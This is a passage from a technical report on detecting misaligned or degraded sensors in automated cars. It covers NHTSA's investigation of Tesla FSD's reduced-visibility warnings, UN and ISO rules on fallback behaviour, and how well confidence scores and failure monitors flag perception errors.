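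A carmaker that moves the system to a new car model could therefore get constant alarms on cars with correctly aligned sensors. It could also get no alarms on cars with misaligned sensors, if the misalignment resembled the training setup. Before relying on the check, the carmaker would have to repeat the tests on the new car, adding known errors to correct calibration values.

### What each check can and cannot detect

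| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect | Main practical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera against lidar (*Cal or No Cal?*) | Relative turns from 0.5° and shifts from 4 cm, and many intrinsic errors in the camera | Which sensor moved, or whether both moved together | Tested on KITTI only |
| Groups of three sensors (Zhang) | Which sensor is faulty, for up to n − 2 faults with n cameras | An error that all the sensors share | Needs several cameras with the same view, and tests used attacks, not small turns |
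| Lidar against the car's motion (*FlowCalib*) | Roll and yaw errors in the lidar, even if the camera agrees with it | Pitch errors on their own, or a camera that has moved | Flags 26% of aligned scans, and used labels to remove traffic |
| Consistency between cameras and a lidar (Lee and colleagues) | Calibration errors that differ between cameras | An error inside the lidar that affects all cameras equally | A good result can give false confidence |
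| Checkerboard and elevation correction (Lee and colleagues) | Wrong beam angles inside the lidar | Movement after the session | Needs a target, so it can't run on the road |
| Correction network with varied training (Zhu and colleagues) | Size and direction of the mismatch between camera and lidar | Which sensor moved | Left errors of 0.5–1.7° and 12–15 cm on sensors that had really moved |

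## The US investigation of Tesla's degraded-camera warnings

Sun glare or fog can make a camera nearly useless even when it sits exactly where its calibration file places it. Alignment checks cannot detect this, so the car needs degradation detection, which is software that determines whether sensing has become too poor for the driving function. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's degradation detection works.

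The investigation concerns camera degradation caused by poor visibility, not by a changed sensor setup. It is relevant here because a car with an unfamiliar or displaced camera also needs software that detects when perception has become unreliable and warns the driver in time, and regulators seldom examine such software in public.

### From four crashes to nine

The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that Tesla now sells as FSD (Supervised). It steers, brakes and follows a route under the driver's supervision, using only cameras.

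NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It published separate summaries for the closing and the opening, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death. NHTSA also listed six more recent incidents to analyse.

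The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from 2,410,002, partly because NHTSA added the 2025 and 2026 model years. These are all the cars equipped with FSD, not cars NHTSA has found to be faulty.

NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

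NHTSA has also narrowed its definition of the alleged defect. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described the defect as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility, which could include bad driving in fog. The current definition covers only a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this definition, a driver-assistance system blinded by glare is not defective if it detects the problem and warns the driver in time. The definition also excludes conditions that the car can clear by itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on.

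The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has opened a separate audit of numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived months after the crashes, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

The count also can't be turned into a crash rate for poor visibility, because NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not for the miles driven in fog, glare or dust.

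### What Tesla's update might have changed

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis almost 21 months later, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article in Electrek, a news site critical of Tesla, takes this as an admission that the update would not have helped in most of the crashes. That is a reasonable reading, although the public summaries don't explain how Tesla judged the other six. Tesla may have lacked the data to tell whether the update would have affected them.

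Even in the three crashes, an earlier warning might have affected the outcome without preventing the crash, since a warning helps only if the driver reacts to it. However, nine crashes are a poor sample for judging the detector as a whole, because they leave out every drive on which a warning came in time and nothing happened. NHTSA's concern covers the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", so it does not consider the matter settled by the update.

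### A fleet that gave up its radar

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving to cameras alone, which was a known change of sensor setup. At that point it developed the degradation detection system, which it sent to new and existing cars as a software update.

Removing radar also made it harder to detect degraded cameras. Radar doesn't use visible light, so glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, and a disagreement between the two can reveal a problem. With cameras alone, the software has to judge the cameras largely from their own images. Comparing the forward-facing cameras with each other helps little when they all face the same low sun.

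None of this shows that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for evidence on this point, including any testing in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 transition and a description of what each sensor contributed in every version of the system from 2020 to 2026. It also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document isn't public, and its title alone doesn't show what it concludes.

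Differences between hardware versions raise a similar problem. During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA asks Tesla for a technical description of the capability, a list of the hardware versions that have it, could use it or are due to receive it, and an explanation of how it differs between them. If photon counting works only on newer cars, or works better on them, a successful test on a newer car would be weak evidence that a car from 2018 can handle glare.

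NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted its detection thresholds because of photon counting. A network that has learned what glare looks like in one kind of image may misjudge it in another, much as the alignment networks described earlier could fail on a car with a different sensor layout.

### Two detectors with few public details

NHTSA names two versions of the detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It asks for the sizes of each version's training, validation and test datasets, and for the cutoff that separates a degraded view from an acceptable one. So both are probably learned classifiers that score the current view and trigger a response when the score crosses the cutoff.

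The first is presumably the older system. The Ranker is probably the update that Tesla began in June 2024, since NHTSA wants to know whether each crashed car had it installed. The name might mean that it ranks images by how badly degraded they are instead of only sorting them into two groups, but no public document confirms this. Tesla also hasn't published what the car does after a trigger, such as whether it slows down or only shows a message.

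For both detectors, NHTSA wants the number of examples in each dataset that show fog, glare or airborne dust, because a detector can score well overall and still fail completely on a rare condition. If a test set contains 10,000 images of glare and 20 of dust, a detector that recognises all the glare and none of the dust still finds 99.8 percent of the degraded images.

NHTSA asked Tesla for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe, but not for a breakdown of the detectors' errors by condition, which would have exposed such a failure directly. If a fifth of the examples for a condition had wrong labels, a sample of ten would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one. If only one in 50 were wrong, the chance would be 18 percent. The sample also can't include conditions for which Tesla has no label, so NHTSA separately asked which conditions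 the system cannot recognise. That question is hard for any company to answer, because it can list only the gaps it has already found.

### From the first glare to the warning

Because an accurate detector can still be too slow, NHTSA asks Tesla to divide the sequence of events into intervals for each condition and level of severity.

| Interval | What a long or short one would mean |
|---|---|
| From the obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it | If long, the detector is slow to notice |
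| From recognition to the decision to stay on or disengage | If long, the car keeps driving on poor data |
| From first detection to the driver's alert | If long, the software has the information and the driver doesn't |
| From the alert to disengagement | If short, the driver has little time to take over |

NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement.

At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres per second. If the driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after the alert and slows at 7 m/s², the car travels 42 metres before braking begins and another 55 metres before it stops. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the car must be at least 97 metres away when the alert comes, or 3.5 seconds at that speed. If the software needs two seconds to recognise the glare and another half-second to issue the alert, the glare must begin when the car is at least 166 metres, or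 six seconds, away.

These numbers are illustrative, and 1.5 seconds assumes an attentive driver. A driver who takes three seconds to react needs another 42 metres. With any plausible numbers, an alert immediately before the crash is too late to help.

To judge how much warning the driver needs, NHTSA must also know how far away the cameras can detect objects. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify an object, and how accurately it measures relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If the system could detect a stationary car in fog from only 60 metres away, a Tesla travelling at 100 km/h would need 55 of those metres for braking, which would leave its software less than 0.2 seconds to respond. The Tesla would have to be going more slowly before the obstacle came into view.

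For each crash, NHTSA wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also wants separate counts of visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts not shown to the driver. The last count could help locate the failure. If a crashed car logged an internal alert that the driver never received, the detector worked but the warning failed. If the car logged nothing, the detector probably missed the condition.

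### Missed conditions and false alarms

NHTSA asks for four counts for each detector:

- true positives, when it correctly reports a degraded view
- false positives, when it reports one although the view is good enough
- true negatives, when it correctly stays silent
- false negatives, when it misses a degraded view

All four are necessary because degraded views are rare. The table compares two settings of the detector's threshold, using an invented example in which 1,000 of 100,000 stretches of driving have a degraded view.

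| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 97,020 | 97.9% |
| Higher | 700 | 300 | 495 | 98,505 | 99.2% |

Raising the threshold removes three-quarters of the false alarms and improves accuracy, but triples the number of missed conditions. In this example, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent accurate. A company that published only the detector's accuracy, or only the reduction in false alarms, could make a more dangerous detector look like an improvement.

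NHTSA seems to have this trade-off in mind. For every FSD update released since 1 April 2023, it asks what Tesla did, such as setting a new threshold or adding training data, to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking or slowing they caused. It also asks whether the change made the system miss more cases of poor visibility. Tesla has good reason to reduce false alarms, since unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision and drivers learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. The request is not evidence that Tesla made its detector less sensitive.

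The counts will still be hard to interpret unless Tesla explains what it counted. A detector that takes four seconds to detect fog could have four seconds' worth of false negatives if Tesla scores every image, but none if it scores whole drives. NHTSA does ask Tesla to define another measure, "regressions", which appears often in Tesla's internal documents about the system. In software engineering, a regression usually means that something works worse than in an earlier version, but Tesla may use the term differently.

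### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. NHTSA asks why it made these changes, and whether it studied how they affected safety and drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

Tesla has not explained the change publicly. It may have found that the chime sounded too often in conditions that FSD could handle, and a milder alert for those conditions could make drivers take the remaining loud ones more seriously. But a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, may not see a silent message on a screen, while a chime can be heard wherever the driver is looking. It is impossible to say whether the change played a part in any of the crashes without knowing when Tesla made it and which crashed cars had the new alert.

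NHTSA wants the confidence value that triggers each current alert and details such as the alert's font size, loudness and duration. It also asks whether drivers can swipe the alert away or turn it off.

Tesla's main argument, as NHTSA has described it, is that the driver is in charge. At a briefing in April 2024, Tesla stressed that its manual, its in-car displays and a YouTube video all tell drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant. This would give Tesla a plausible defence, because an attentive driver can see fog through the windscreen without a warning from the car.

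Drivers can see fog without knowing how well the cameras see through it. With the sun visor down, a driver may see the road well while glare impairs a camera. FSD may also have handled earlier patches of haze without trouble, so the driver may not expect it to fail. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The 2023 recall for misaligned cameras involved a similar danger, because drivers could have relied on functions that had become unavailable without warning.

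Tesla's public statements weaken its argument about vigilance. On 14 May 2024, an NHTSA division chief told Tesla by email that its social media posts conflicted with its instructions to drivers and might encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur. NHTSA attached the email to its first request. Its July 2026 letter lists 15 later examples. When a user posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, chief executive Elon Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

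NHTSA asks whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. It also asks for any data on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene. Five seconds of warning may be enough for a driver with hands near the wheel but not for one looking at a phone, so a regulator can't judge the warning time without evidence of what drivers are doing.

### Tesla's reply and the state of the case

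Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 questions, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency agreed.

| Due 12 August | Due 23 September |
|---|---|
| Time to recognition, alert and disengagement | Alerts, their triggers and thresholds |
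| Detection range in fog, smoke and glare | Changes made to reduce false alarms |
| Reasons for the yellow, silent alert | Details of each crash |
| Error counts and training data for the two detectors | Photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and "regressions" |
| | Tests and design changes related to the alleged defect |

As of early December 2026, none of the answers appear to be public. The maximum penalty for missing the deadlines is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series, but Tesla may have met them and kept its answers confidential, as it did with earlier ones. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it sought similar protection for data on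 22 reported incidents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that another response has no public version because Tesla's request covers all of it.

NHTSA can read this material even when the public can't, so it can still reach a decision, but outside researchers can't check Tesla's error rates or compare them with those of other carmakers. The public account of the crashes comes almost entirely from NHTSA's summaries, which include only a few sentences about Tesla's analysis. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the March upgrade, according to the version of Bloomberg's article in Transport Topics.

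NHTSA has not found a defect. An engineering analysis is a deeper stage of investigation that can involve technical tests and comparisons with other manufacturers' cars. The agency may close it without action or seek a recall. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes this stage within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. There appears to have been no recall or closure so far.

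## What safety rules require when sensing degrades

A driver using Tesla's FSD is supposed to watch the road throughout, but one using an automated lane keeping system may do something else until the car prompts them to take over. The car therefore has to handle degraded sensing by itself until they do, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how.

UN Regulation 157 covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original 2021 version limited speed to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added automatic lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. A Council of the EU document lists further changes to the regulation among the proposals for a UN vote in June 2026, so some details of the 2023 text may be out of date.

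### From the self-check to a standstill

The carmaker must declare the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target ahead. The minimum is 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. These figures assume braking at 5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h stops in 77 metres, which leaves 13 metres, or just under half a second, for the software to react.

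The car must continuously check for failures and check its detection range. One example in the regulation is confirming that the car has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance since starting. The driver can't activate the system until the self-check succeeds. If the actual range is shorter than declared, the system must lower its maximum speed to match. A range of 60 metres, for instance, is enough for 80 km/h.

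If the system detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the requirements, the sequence is as follows:

1. It immediately asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration.
2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop the car unless the situation requires it.
3. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the request more urgent and adds a vibration if the car is moving.
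4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first request.
5. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may mean changing lanes to the hard shoulder.
6. It switches itself off, and the driver can't reactivate it until the next time the car starts.

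The table shows how far a car travels after the request if nobody responds and it doesn't slow down during the first ten seconds.

| Speed | Minimum detection range | First ten seconds | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At 100 km/h, a car that drives on for 17 seconds with a known sensor failure covers about four times its minimum detection range. This is acceptable only if the remaining sensors are good enough to drive with for that long.

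After a severe failure, the system may begin the manoeuvre at once. A single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation.

### One tilted camera, clause by clause

Suppose a front camera 1.4 metres above the road has slipped and points half a degree too low, while the calibration file still holds the old angle. The car is travelling at 100 km/h on a flat road. Its declared range is 90 metres, and its software computes distances from this camera alone.

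If the camera points half a degree too low, an object 58 metres away appears to be 90 metres away. The car can then pass the regulation's example self-check without having detected anything beyond 58 metres. If the camera points half a degree too high, an object has to be 205 metres away to appear 90 metres away, and the car will probably fail. The check is therefore lenient when the car overestimates distances, which is the more dangerous error, and strict when it underestimates them. Comparing the camera with a radar would avoid this flaw, and the regulation permits this because its own check is only an example.

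The regulation requires self-checks "at all times", but its main clauses set no limit on how long the system may take to detect a failure. It leaves that time, one of the intervals NHTSA has asked Tesla to report, to the carmaker's safety demonstration. Until the system detects the tilt, it brakes too late. If it responds to a stopped car that appears to be 90 metres away, the car is really 58 metres away. With the same half-second to react, the system has to brake at 8.6 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² to avoid a collision, which may be impossible on a wet road.

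The regulation's definition of a failure includes the failure of a single sensor. A tilted camera still produces good images, though, so a carmaker could call the tilt a "perception malfunction without failure". A separate clause says that a single malfunction of this kind "should not induce hazardous event" and requires the carmaker to show how the design prevents one. Treating the tilt as a failure seems more natural, because the car can no longer measure distances well enough to meet the braking requirements. It also leads to a clearer outcome, since only a failure triggers the immediate request to the driver.

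A tilted camera isn't a severe failure by itself, so the car normally drives on for at least ten seconds after issuing a takeover request. During that time, it can use distances from a forward radar or lidar if it has one. Otherwise, it has to rely on camera distances known to be wrong. The carmaker must declare which severe failures lead to an immediate stop, and there is a strong case for including a tilted camera when the car has no other forward sensor.

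A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but it may do so only if no failure limits its ability to change lanes safely. A tilted front camera could be such a failure, and the car might then have to stop in its own lane on a motorway.

The regulation forbids activating the system while it can't meet the requirements. The car should therefore store the fault across restarts until a workshop has measured the camera, because the same tilted camera would pass the example check again the next morning. The car's data recorder must log the takeover request, its time and the reason "system failure", but it doesn't have to record which sensor was at fault.

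### The new rules for automated driving

The global rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 go beyond lane keeping and also cover driverless vehicles. They come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and each country decides how to bring the regulation into its own law.

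Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft. The regulation will be adopted and take effect six months after the notice unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. More than half of the members voted in June, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so the regulation will very probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

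In the United States, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft, including on how it might relate to future domestic rules. The agency has also been consulting since July on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, and will continue until July 2027. The guidance may include chapters on maintenance and continuous safety monitoring.

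The new rules contain far fewer numbers than Regulation 157. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global version, quotes a requirement to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant" to the driving task. The analysis found no quantitative performance requirements and no mandatory technology, so the draft presumably has no equivalent of Regulation 157's 90-metre detection range or ten-second wait.

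According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both versions rely mainly on the carmaker's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

One advantage of a safety case for learned perception is that it can cover whatever matters for a particular design, while a fixed track test may show little about a model's weaknesses on other roads. But the safety case's quality depends on whether the carmaker and the assessor think of the right questions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British government has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them.

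The new rules may make a tilted camera easier to classify. They refer to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Under a proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, these terms cover any failure in the system's ability to drive under its approved conditions. On that reading, it wouldn't matter whether the camera was broken or just pointing the wrong way.

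### Monitoring cars in service

Monitoring a whole fleet can reveal a misalignment before any known crash, as it did in Tesla's 2023 recall.

The European Commission has proposed measures that could give an earlier warning than crashes do. It tested two of them on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, scoring each by the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of crashes from normal driving and 0.5 for guessing. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

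These measures could fail if they relied on distances estimated by a car with a tilted camera. The car would overestimate the gap ahead and report that it was keeping a safe distance. The carmaker would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the camera, such as sudden braking recorded by the motion sensors or the number of failed alignment checks across the fleet.

Under the new rules, carmakers must report when a car fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for the safe state at the end of a fallback. But according to a proposal from the engineering body SAE, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, they don't have to report that a car reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. If a car with a tilted camera stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, the carmaker might therefore not have to report it.

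### When nobody can take over

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the new rules distinguish between features that need a person ready to take over and features that don't. A feature of the second kind can't hand a sensor problem to a driver, so it has to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition by itself.

If a robotaxi's front camera is tilted, stopping at once limits how far it drives on bad data but may leave passengers in live traffic. Driving to a lay-by avoids that but relies on the degraded sensors for longer. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that features must aim for a safe and legal stopping place when the car leaves its approved driving conditions, whether or not they need a fallback driver. It proposed this wording to correct draft guidance that had suggested a lower standard for cars that don't need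 one.

Regulators were still working out the details in autumn 2026. A British paper lists open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, and whether to disable the feature afterwards. The last question matters for a misaligned sensor because a robotaxi that stops and then starts again still has the fault.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group have proposed clearer rules for cars with a fallback driver. The car would go straight to a mitigated risk condition if there wasn't enough time for a handover, or if the driver wasn't suitably engaged when that time ran out. The wait would therefore depend on the situation, whereas Regulation 157 sets the same ten-second minimum for every failure that isn't severe.

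### Four standards for different parts of the problem

Regulations state what a carmaker must achieve, and engineers use industry standards to work out how. Two of the main standards are ISO 26262 and the newer ISO 21448. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers systems that can behave dangerously without such faults, particularly those that rely on sensors to understand their surroundings.

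ISO 21448 covers a known change, such as using a detector trained on an SUV's sensor data in a small car, because no part is faulty. It also covers sun glare.

An unknown change is harder to assign to one of the two standards. The factory error behind Ford's 2020 recall looks like the kind of systematic fault that ISO 26262 is meant to prevent. A bracket that slips after a knock is a mechanical problem, but the wrong distances it produces are a malfunction of the electronic system. A small drift from heat might be too much for the perception model even if it stays within the sensor's specification and no part is faulty. If a carmaker has separate teams for the two standards, each could easily expect the other to deal with alignment.

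ISO 26262 also deals with time. Its fault-tolerant time interval runs from the moment a fault occurs to the moment it could cause a hazardous event if no safety mechanism stepped in. The system has to detect the fault and respond within that interval:

detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and its camera slips when a stopped car is 90 metres ahead. Without braking, it would hit the stopped car in 3.2 seconds. It needs 48 metres to stop under full braking at 8 m/s², so it must start braking within 1.5 seconds. An alignment check that waits for repeated alarms over ten seconds is too slow here, although it could be fast enough for a mount that loosens over weeks.

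This is compatible with the ten-second wait in Regulation 157, because ISO 26262 allows a period of emergency operation between the first response to a fault and the safe state. The car could switch to radar distances within a second and then wait ten seconds for the driver. It can't rely on the takeover request alone, because the driver may not react before a crash.

Two newer documents deal more directly with learned systems. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including training and testing datasets. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. The table shows how all four documents apply to a changed sensor setup.

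| Document | Question raised by a known change | Question raised by an unknown change |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | None, if all parts work as designed | Can the car detect the fault and respond in time? |
| ISO 21448 | Does the model perform well enough with the new view? | How much drift within the specification can the model tolerate? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Do the training and test data suit the new sensors? | Do the test data include small alignment errors? |
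| UL 4600 | Does the safety argument still hold for the new vehicle? | What evidence supports the claim that the alignment check works? |

### Does a new sensor setup need a new assessment?

The main clauses of Regulation 157 don't mention training data, calibration or alignment. A carmaker must demonstrate the safety of its design to a technical service, which carries out tests for the approval authority. The technical service could ask which cameras recorded the training data, but the main clauses don't require anyone to show that those cameras match the ones on the car.

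Under the regulation, an approval covers one vehicle type, meaning vehicles that have the same system design and don't differ in features that "significantly influence" the system's performance. The carmaker must notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle. The authority can then require a new approval, extend the old one after more tests, or just revise the paperwork if the change is unlikely to have "appreciable adverse effects".

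Lowering the cameras by 50 centimetres would have to go through this process, but the outcome depends on the authority's judgement. That judgement is hard because a similar move in CamShift hurt StreamPETR far more than BEVFormer, and drawings of the two vehicles wouldn't show which kind of detector each one used. The clause on modifications wasn't written with neural networks in mind. It also requires that "the foot controls still meet the requirements", wording that presumably comes from an older regulation about pedals.

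An unknown change doesn't trigger this process, because a car whose camera has slipped still belongs to the approved type. If an error happens in the factory, the rules on conformity of production apply, since every car must match the approved type. But authorities normally inspect for this only once every two years, so they could miss an error like Ford's in 2020, which lasted two days. After the sale, the carmaker must have a process for keeping the system compliant throughout its life. It must also show that wear and ageing won't reduce the detection range below the minimum, but that requirement doesn't cover a badly fitted windscreen.

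The question could become more pressing under Regulation 185. In an October 2026 paper, the British government and its vehicle approval agency discussed letting suppliers get approval for an automated driving system as a separate unit, as they already can for parts such as lights and tyres. One advantage they list is avoiding repeated assessments for different vehicle types. That makes sense for a tyre, but approving a learned perception system based on one vehicle could hide the cross-rig gap. The paper also proposes validation in vehicles, which would address the problem if it covered the perception model on each new sensor setup.

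A Dutch proposal from the same month comes closer to regulating the training data. It would require carmakers to have a management system for AI that covers the data lifecycle, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in operation. An auditor could then check whether the carmaker has a procedure for deciding when a new camera position calls for new data. The proposal regulates the organisation rather than the model, and is partly meant to avoid a new approval for every model update. That is sensible for frequent small updates, but a carmaker can have a documented procedure and still test its models poorly.

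Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, offers a more direct way to measure the loss. Its 2026 robustness tests repeat collision-avoidance scenarios under altered conditions to see how well the car still responds. A carmaker could test the effect of a sensor change the same way, by repeating a braking test with the camera aimed half a degree too low and recording how much later the car begins to brake.

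## Choosing the signal and threshold that trigger a safe response

Engineers know about a sensor fault in a track test because they created it, but on the road the car's software has to infer the fault from a signal it can compute while driving. The car reacts when that signal crosses a threshold. The candidate signal that needs the least extra computation is the confidence score, which the detector already attaches to every bounding box.

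### Does confidence fall when the sensors change?

Researchers use the expected calibration error (ECE) to measure how far confidence scores can be trusted. "Calibration" here refers to the scores, not to a sensor's position or optics. If a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of about 0.8, about 800 of them should be real objects. If only 600 are, those scores are 20 percentage points too high.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use a version for object detectors. They sort the boxes into 25 bins by score and compute

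ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |s_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, n is the total number of boxes, s_b is the average score in the bin, and p_b is the share of the bin's boxes that match a real object. The best possible value is zero.

Researchers tested PETR on camera images and a similar detector on lidar data, using both ordinary and artificially degraded nuScenes recordings. With the degraded recordings, the average error in the confidence scores rose from 8.6 to 13.0 percent for the camera detector and from 15.5 to 22.5 percent for the lidar detector, so the scores did not fall in proportion to detection quality.

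The team then corrected the lidar detector's scores with a curve fitted to labelled, undegraded data. The table shows how well this correction worked.

| Lidar data | ECE after correction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.9% |
| Random points removed | 4.4% |
| Motion blur | 4.7% |
| Fog | 6.4% |
| Snow | 7.4% |
| 16, 8 or 4 beams instead of 32 | 8.6% |
| Misaligned by 1, 2 or 3 degrees | 11.0% |

Removing beams resembles a known switch to a cheaper lidar, while the misalignment is an unknown change. Both disrupted the scores more than snow did. The misalignment figure probably understates the problem. A slipped bracket affects every frame, but the degraded data follow the method in *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which misaligns only 20, 40 or 60 percent of frames, depending on severity.

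These tests isolate two changes to a lidar, but only by editing recordings from one car. The camera detector's tests covered weather, lighting and blur. The known change that matters most to a carmaker is moving a camera to a new position and giving the detector the correct calibration file. Nobody seems to have measured the detector's confidence after that change.

Other results suggest that the effect depends on the task. *Calib3D* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured ECE for a network that labels individual lidar points. ECE rose only from 2.45 to 2.58 percent when beams were missing and to 4.25 percent in a test imitating a different lidar, compared with 13.79 percent in snow. One likely reason is that the measure covers only points the lidar returned, so a pedestrian whom no beam hits leaves no points to label wrongly. ECE for detectors similarly counts only the boxes a detector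 reports, not the objects it misses.

For a known change, a carmaker can refit the correction to the model's scores using labelled recordings from the new vehicle. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that this is difficult without labels, which a car whose camera has just slipped does not have. The scores may then be too low or too high.

### Looking for objects the detector missed

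When a detector misses an object, it produces no box for that object and so no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) compares several ways to detect such misses in a lidar detector. It counts a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. About 15 percent of the test frames were failures.

The table gives the area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how many good frames each monitor flagged when set to catch 95 percent of the failures.

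| Monitor | Area under the curve | Good frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
| Unusual internal features | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained on features from one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| TRIM, trained on features from four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

Low confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with missed objects. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because such frames tend to contain more objects, and the highest confidence score in a frame is usually higher when there are more objects. The "unusual features" monitor measures how far the network's internal values for a frame lie from those for the 50 most similar good training frames. TRIM instead uses labelled examples to learn which internal values accompany a miss.

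Even TRIM isn't accurate enough to control a car by itself. At the 95 percent setting, about 18 percent of alarms would be correct, barely above the 15 percent of all frames that are failures. All the tests used the same lidar, so these results don't show how the monitors would perform with a different one.

### What each signal can miss

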